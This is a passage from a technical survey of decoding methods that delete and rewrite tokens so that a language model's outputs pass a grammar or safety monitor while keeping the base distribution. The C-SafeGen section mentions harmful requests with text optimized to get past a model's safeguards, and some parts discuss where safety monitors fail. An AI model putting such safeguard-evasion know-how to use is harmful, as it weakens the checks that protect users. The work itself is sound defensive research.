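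## Methods that delete tokens and try again

A system with a single draft can delete part of it and write that part again, whereas weighting compares several drafts to correct for openings that appear too often. Melcer and colleagues point out that several published methods differ only in how far they go back after a rejection. Token redrawing deletes only the rejected token, restarting deletes the whole text, and other methods choose the distance at random.

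The distance affects the output distribution. The table shows the two-letter example, in which the monitor forbids AA. The middle row shows Melcer and colleagues' own method, explained below.

| What the system deletes after AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| A random number of letters | 41.7% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Everything (P*) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

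### Restarting with a memory

Plain restarting can produce the same failing text many times. Adaptive rejection sampling, an older statistical method, prevents this by removing each failed text from the possible outputs.

For each prefix, the system stores the probability that the base model, continuing from there, avoids every failure recorded so far. These values all start at 1. When a text fails, its value drops to 0, and the value for each of its shorter prefixes falls by the probability of reaching the failure from that prefix. The system then generates the next draft with the exact per-token rule, using these values in place of the pass probability h.

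In the two-letter example, a failure at AA lowers the number for A from 1 to 1/2 and the number for the empty text from 1 to 3/4. The next draft can't fail, and it starts with A with probability 0.5 × 0.5/0.75 = 1/3. The average number of drafts falls from 1.33 to 1.25.

The drafts that pass follow P* exactly, even while the memory is nearly empty. Each draft is a sample from P with the recorded failures removed and the rest rescaled. The system never removes a passing output, so on every attempt a passing output x has probability P(x)/s, where s is the share of P not yet ruled out. Since s is the same for all passing outputs, their relative probabilities don't change, and the memory affects only how many attempts the system needs.

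### Two versions of ASAp

ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures) uses this kind of memory and appears in two versions in the literature. In the original version, by Park and colleagues, the system masks forbidden tokens while it writes each draft, so every draft passes. The first draft comes from the same distorted distribution as ordinary masking, and the system corrects later drafts using information from earlier ones. In the two-letter example, AB makes up 50% of first outputs, 41.7% of second outputs and 37.5% of third outputs, because the system detects the problem with A only after a draft has started with it. This version is exact only in the limit of many samples.

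When a draft fails in Melcer and colleagues' version, the system records the failure and starts again, without masking. This version is exact from the first output, and they used it in the banned-letter experiment. Parys and colleagues also identify masking as the cause of the original method's bias.

The original ASAp algorithm can take a long time to converge. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, most of which required writing short programs. On some problems, the KL divergence had hardly improved by the last sample. On one problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On another, ASAp had barely converged and produced 69 correct programs, while masking, which happened to favour the most likely answer, produced 363.

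### Recording the neighbours of a failure

Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS) is the exact method by Parys and colleagues that needed only 1.11 drafts per SQL query. Besides the text that failed, CARS records every token that a grammar program lists as invalid at each position the draft passed through. It stores these tokens in a tree of ruled-out prefixes.

In their example, a valid output consists of the digits 0 and 1 separated by plus signs, such as "1+0+1". The model writes "0++", which is invalid. Recording only this prefix removes 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.09, of the base model's probability. CARS removes three amounts:

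- 0.30 for tokens that cannot begin an expression
- 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.25 for tokens that cannot follow "0"
- 0.09 for the second plus sign after "0+"

The total is about 0.64, although the paper prints 0.63. The next draft therefore comes from the remaining 36% of the probability instead of 91%. Drafts that pass add to the tree in the same way. CARS never removes a passing output, so the proof of exactness still applies.

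The table shows how many drafts each exact method needed to produce 100 valid outputs. The XML files were inputs for a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by running software on many altered inputs.

| Method | XML files | Molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Plain restarting | over 2,000 | 793 |
| Recording only failed texts | over 2,000 | 220 |
| Ruling out invalid first tokens | 893 | 765 |
| CARS | 440 | 183 |

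The fuzzer reached about 7,985 lines of code starting from the CARS files and 7,115 starting from files written with masking. For molecules, the diversity score was 0.85 with CARS and 0.82 with masking, which is within the variation between runs. Chemical validity differed more, at 0.87 with CARS and 0.70 with masking.

CARS works best when many failures share an opening. Parys and colleagues give the counterexample of a rule that requires a particular token at position 20. The model writes 19 unrestricted tokens before it can break the rule, so each failure rules out very little. A safety monitor that rejects an idea probably causes the same problem, because the idea can be worded in many ways and follow many openings.

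A neural monitor can't check the whole vocabulary at every position. CARS remains exact if it skips those checks, but it then records little beyond the failures it encounters. That record applies to only one prompt, so it is more useful for a fuzzer, which needs hundreds of outputs from the same prompt, than for a chatbot, which usually needs one.

### Choosing how far to go back

Melcer and colleagues call their method approximately aligned decoding, or AprAD. It borrows a step from speculative decoding, a technique for making large models faster. In speculative decoding, a small model writes several tokens and the large model checks them in order. The system keeps each token with probability

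min(1, large model's probability / small model's probability).

The method replaces the first token it rejects with one drawn from the tokens to which the small model gave too little probability, and it discards everything after that point. The resulting text has exactly the large model's distribution.

AprAD replaces the small model with the ASAp distribution from before the failure, and the large model with the ASAp distribution after the failure is removed. After AA fails, the probability of starting with A falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so AprAD keeps the first A two thirds of the time and must then write B as the second letter. The other third of the time, it replaces the first A with B and continues from there.

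AprAD makes AB less common than redrawing does, but still too common. Its speculative step gives the right distribution only if the system applies it to every draft, including drafts of AB that pass. AprAD applies it only after a failure, so it always keeps the A in those drafts.

The correction is much better when the failure is very likely. If B follows A with probability 0.0001, AprAD keeps the A only about once in 5,000 failures. AB then has a probability of 0.00015, compared with 0.0001 under P* and 0.5 under redrawing.

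Melcer and colleagues' simulation with 27 three-letter strings compares the distortion and computation of each method. The last two columns give the number of model runs per delivered token. As before, KL values around 0.0014 are sampling noise.

| Forbidden strings | KL, redrawing | KL, AprAD | KL, ASAp | Runs, AprAD | Runs, ASAp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.0075 | 0.0046 | 0.0014 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
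| AAA and AAC | 0.0429 | 0.0157 | 0.0012 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| All that start with A, except AAC | 0.3836 | 0.1540 | 0.0014 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| All but AAA, AAB, ABA and BAA | 0.1771 | 0.0521 | 0.0000 | 2.14 | 3.64 |
| All but AAA and BAA | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 2.65 | 5.70 |

AprAD removes about 40% to 70% of the distortion in the first four rows. ASAp needs only slightly more runs than AprAD in the first three rows, but about 70% and 115% more in the last two, where few strings pass. The difference also grows with length.

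The methods were also tested on programming tasks, using a monitor that rejects calls to functions that don't exist. For a 15-billion-parameter model, the monitor changed at least one answer on 233 tasks. On those tasks, 21.4% of the model's attempts were correct without a filter, 22.1% with redrawing, 25.9% with AprAD and 26.1% with ASAp. AprAD ran the model 1.08 times per token and ASAp 1.56 times. Redrawing removed many of the invalid names but rarely made the program correct, which suggests that earlier code often needed to change.

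AprAD would help much less against failures that can be worded in many ways. In the earlier example, the base model opens with unsafe content 20% of the time, and the monitor then flags 95% of the wordings. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely flagged wordings, each written in a single step. Removing one of them lowers the probability of the opening from 20% to 19.985%, so AprAD keeps the opening 99.9% of the time. Even over the roughly 19 failures before a wording passes, it abandons the opening only about 1.4% of the time. The final share of unsafe answers is 19.7%, almost the same as with redrawing, but it would be 1.2% under P*.

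### Going back before a token fails

AdapTrack, a code-completion method by Li and colleagues, checks every possible next token at each new prefix, before the model chooses one. It adds up the probability of the forbidden tokens and then decides again whether to keep the earlier tokens.

In the matrix example, ruling out "rank" after "matrix_" lowers the correct probability of starting with "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps that start with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%. Otherwise it deletes the start and chooses another, which often leads to the correct function, linalg.matrix_rank.

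In the two-letter example, AdapTrack reconsiders the A regardless of whether the next letter would have been A or B, and its outputs follow P*. On real code that used an older version of a library, it completed function names correctly up to 38.93% more often than masking, in relative terms. On two general programming benchmarks, the largest relative gains were 7.84% and 6.42%. But AdapTrack needs a monitor that can check the whole vocabulary at every position.

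### Rewriting a finished draft

Another approach starts with a complete draft that passes and revises it repeatedly. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, use Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each new sample is a random change to the previous one. The first draft x comes from ordinary masking. At each step, the system picks a point in x, deletes everything after it and writes a new ending with masking. It replaces x with the new draft y with probability

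min(1, [P(y) × r(x | y)] / [P(x) × r(y | x)]),

where r(y | x) is the probability of proposing y when the current draft is x. If the system rejects y, it keeps x. The unknown pass rate G would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

The formula is simplest when the system rewrites the whole text every time. Masking proposes y with probability P(y)/∏α(y), where ∏α(y) is the product of the accepted masses along y. The acceptance probability then becomes

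min(1, ∏α(y)/∏α(x)).

The chain therefore uses the same importance weights as before, but it compares two drafts at a time. In the two-letter example, it always accepts a proposed move from AB to BA, but accepts one from BA to AB only half the time. The probability of AB is 50% for the first draft, 37.5% after one step, 34.4% after two and 33.6% after three. Three steps use four drafts in total, and choosing among four independent drafts by weight gives AB 37.3% of the time.

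Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested three ways to choose the cut. One gives every position the same chance, another favours positions where the model was uncertain, and the third always rewrites everything. After ten steps on Park and colleagues' benchmark, the measured KL divergence was lower than masking's by factors of 2.11, 2.42 and 5.07 respectively. They measured divergence from P instead of P*, so each measurement includes the unavoidable log(1/G). The divergence from P* must therefore have fallen by larger factors.

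In a test with a database program, the base model produced a valid file in 2 of 500 attempts, so restarting was impractical. Fuzzing from files produced by ten-step chains covered up to 33.70% of the program's branches, compared with 28.26% for masking and 29.91% for the original ASAp. The chain that favoured uncertain positions covered the most, although its distribution was the furthest from P* of the three chains. Small revisions to one file may be especially useful for finding bugs, so branch coverage isn't a reliable measure of how closely a method matches P*.

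### A random walk that adds and deletes tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues designed an algorithm called VGB for systems with an imperfect estimate v of the pass probability h. The system starts with an empty text. At each step it does nothing with probability 1/2, which helps the walk settle into a stable distribution. Otherwise it chooses one move, with probability proportional to these weights:

- deleting the last token: v(prefix)
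- adding a particular token: p(token | prefix) × v(prefix + token)

In the address example, suppose v equals h. After "Sure", the weight for deleting that word is 0.1, the weight for beginning the harmless question is 0.1 × 1, and the weight for beginning the address is 0.9 × 0, so the system is equally likely to delete "Sure" or begin the harmless question.

The finished texts follow P* even if v is wrong for unfinished ones. Each link joins a prefix s to a longer prefix s + t. If P(s) is the probability that the base model's output begins with s, then P(s) times the weight for adding t equals P(s + t) × v(s + t). P(s + t) times the weight for deleting t equals the same number. In the long run, the walk therefore crosses each link equally often in both directions, and the time it spends at any text is proportional to the sum of these numbers over that text's links.

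A finished text x has only one link, with weight P(x) × v(x). If the final check is exact, v(x) is 1 for a passing text and 0 for any other, so the walk visits passing texts in proportion to P(x). The estimates for unfinished texts affect only how long the walk takes, not this proportion.

If v is always within a constant factor of h, the walk comes close to its long-run distribution after about H² steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, where H is the number of tokens. The walk may stop at an unfinished text and have to be repeated up to about H times, for a total of about H³ steps. Rohatgi and colleagues note that making the walk spend more time at finished texts would reduce the total to about H².

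For a 500-token answer, H² is 250,000 steps, while ordinary generation takes 500. If the answer had 25 sentences and each were treated as one unit, H² would be 625 steps, but each step would require writing and checking whole sentences. Quadratic growth is still far slower than the exponential growth of plain restarting. VGB also avoids the growing errors from a slightly biased or delayed estimate, because it can delete a bad choice after the problem becomes apparent in the estimate.

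If v is accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker. The required number of steps grows with H⁵, and the proof shows only that most answers that are likely under P* don't become extremely rare.

The experiments stopped at the first finished text, a shortcut that the theory doesn't cover and that can bias the output. In the two-letter example, with v set to 1 for every accepted prefix, the first finished text is AB 40% of the time. This is closer to the 33.3% under P* than the 50% that redrawing gives.

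Even with this shortcut, VGB usually came closer to P* than choosing tokens one at a time with the same estimate. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 (standard error 8.0), against 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for the token-by-token method. The two methods produced similar types of test cases and similar numbers of distinct ones.

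In another experiment, the model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e". The experiment used no trained estimate, and v depended only on whether the text so far passed the filter and how many tokens were left. Across a broad range of settings, an AI judge found VGB's sentences more coherent than those produced by masking. This suggests that deleting tokens can improve text generated with a simple yes-or-no filter, although VGB generally needed more computation.

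### Computing the correction in advance

Deletion methods use failed attempts during generation to identify openings that are unlikely to pass. SHIM, a method by Özgü and colleagues, learns to identify them before the system is used. The developers sample 1,000 texts from the base model for each grammar and label each one by whether the finished text is valid. They then train a small classifier to predict h from the candidate token and the internal state of the program that checks the grammar. During generation, the system multiplies the masked probabilities by these predictions, as FUDGE does, and never deletes tokens.

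The table shows averages of the published results for 14 grammars from a program-writing benchmark. KL is the divergence of each method's distribution from P*, measured on valid texts sampled from the base model. The original ASAp adapted over only 100 samples.

| Method | Average KL | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
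| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, using only the next token | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression was closer to P* than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also faster, probably because it avoided openings that force long endings. It did better than masking on three of four database queries with larger vocabularies, and worse on the fourth.

SHIM can use such a small classifier because a grammar checker's state already records much of what determines whether the text can still pass. A neural safety monitor has no comparable summary, so a classifier that predicts h for the monitor has to read the text itself, as FUDGE's does.

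### Deleting unsafe claims

*C-SafeGen* uses deletion to filter unsafe text, one claim at a time. It treats a claim as finished when a full stop or line break becomes likely and the claim has reached a minimum length. A safety model then scores the text. If the score for "safe" doesn't exceed the scores for the unsafe categories by a chosen margin, the system deletes the latest claim and writes it again. If new attempts keep failing this test, the system adds noise to the language model's stored calculations or hides part of them. This may help it get past the failed passage, but the new text no longer comes from the base model.

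The safety guarantee is a statistical upper bound on the average risk for prompts similar to a calibration set. To calculate it, the developers run the whole system on the calibration prompts, average the risk scores of the answers, and apply a standard inequality. For example, an average of 5% over 500 prompts gives a bound of at most 7.8% with 95% confidence. A similar test identifies settings that keep the risk below a chosen limit. In experiments with a limit of 10%, the risk stayed below the limit for all the selected settings.

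The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of attack that are missing from the calibration prompts. It also doesn't cover harmful text that the safety model fails to detect, because the same model produces the risk score and decides what to delete.

The tests used two sets of harmful requests, with added text optimized to get around the language model's safeguards. Deleting claims gave the lowest measured risk of the six methods compared. It took about 7 seconds per answer, or less than 5 when the safety model reused its calculations for claims it had already checked. Generating ten answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds, and its measured risk was higher.

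*C-SafeGen* also presents a proof that its outputs follow P* when the system doesn't alter the stored calculations. That result is false in general, because rewriting only the flagged claim is the same as redrawing larger pieces, which produces P(x)/∏α(x). If each letter in the two-letter example counts as a claim, AB still makes up half of the outputs.

The mistake is in the sum over failed attempts. Suppose a particular acceptable claim has probability v and the safety model rejects each attempt with probability u. The claim's final probability is

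v + uv + u²v + … = v/(1 − u).

The proof mistakenly multiplies every term by an extra factor of 1 − u, so the sum comes out as v and the distortion disappears. This doesn't affect the risk bound, which depends only on the measured scores.

### Deletion after the user has seen the text

All of these methods are easier to use while the text is still hidden from the user. AprAD and AdapTrack may go back to the first token, and a Markov chain may replace an entire finished answer. If the system displayed every step of VGB, text would appear and disappear thousands of times.

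With a buffer, the system can delete and rewrite text it hasn't displayed yet. If it displays a token only after the monitor has accepted the next b tokens, each displayed token follows the exact per-token rule, except that h becomes the probability that the monitor accepts the next b tokens. In the address example, waiting for one more token before displaying "Sure" is enough to produce P*, because the rejection comes immediately after that word.

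The remaining distortion comes from choices that lead to a rejection more than b tokens later, so a longer buffer reduces it. The display may pause while the system rewrites the hidden part. If the displayed text has no acceptable continuation, the system must either refuse or retract what it has shown.

Retracting displayed text can restore the right distribution of final answers, but the user may already have read or copied the deleted words. If the monitor removed them because they were dangerous, the system has still disclosed them. Deletion is even less useful once the output has had an effect elsewhere, such as when a voice assistant has spoken a sentence or a coding agent has run a command.
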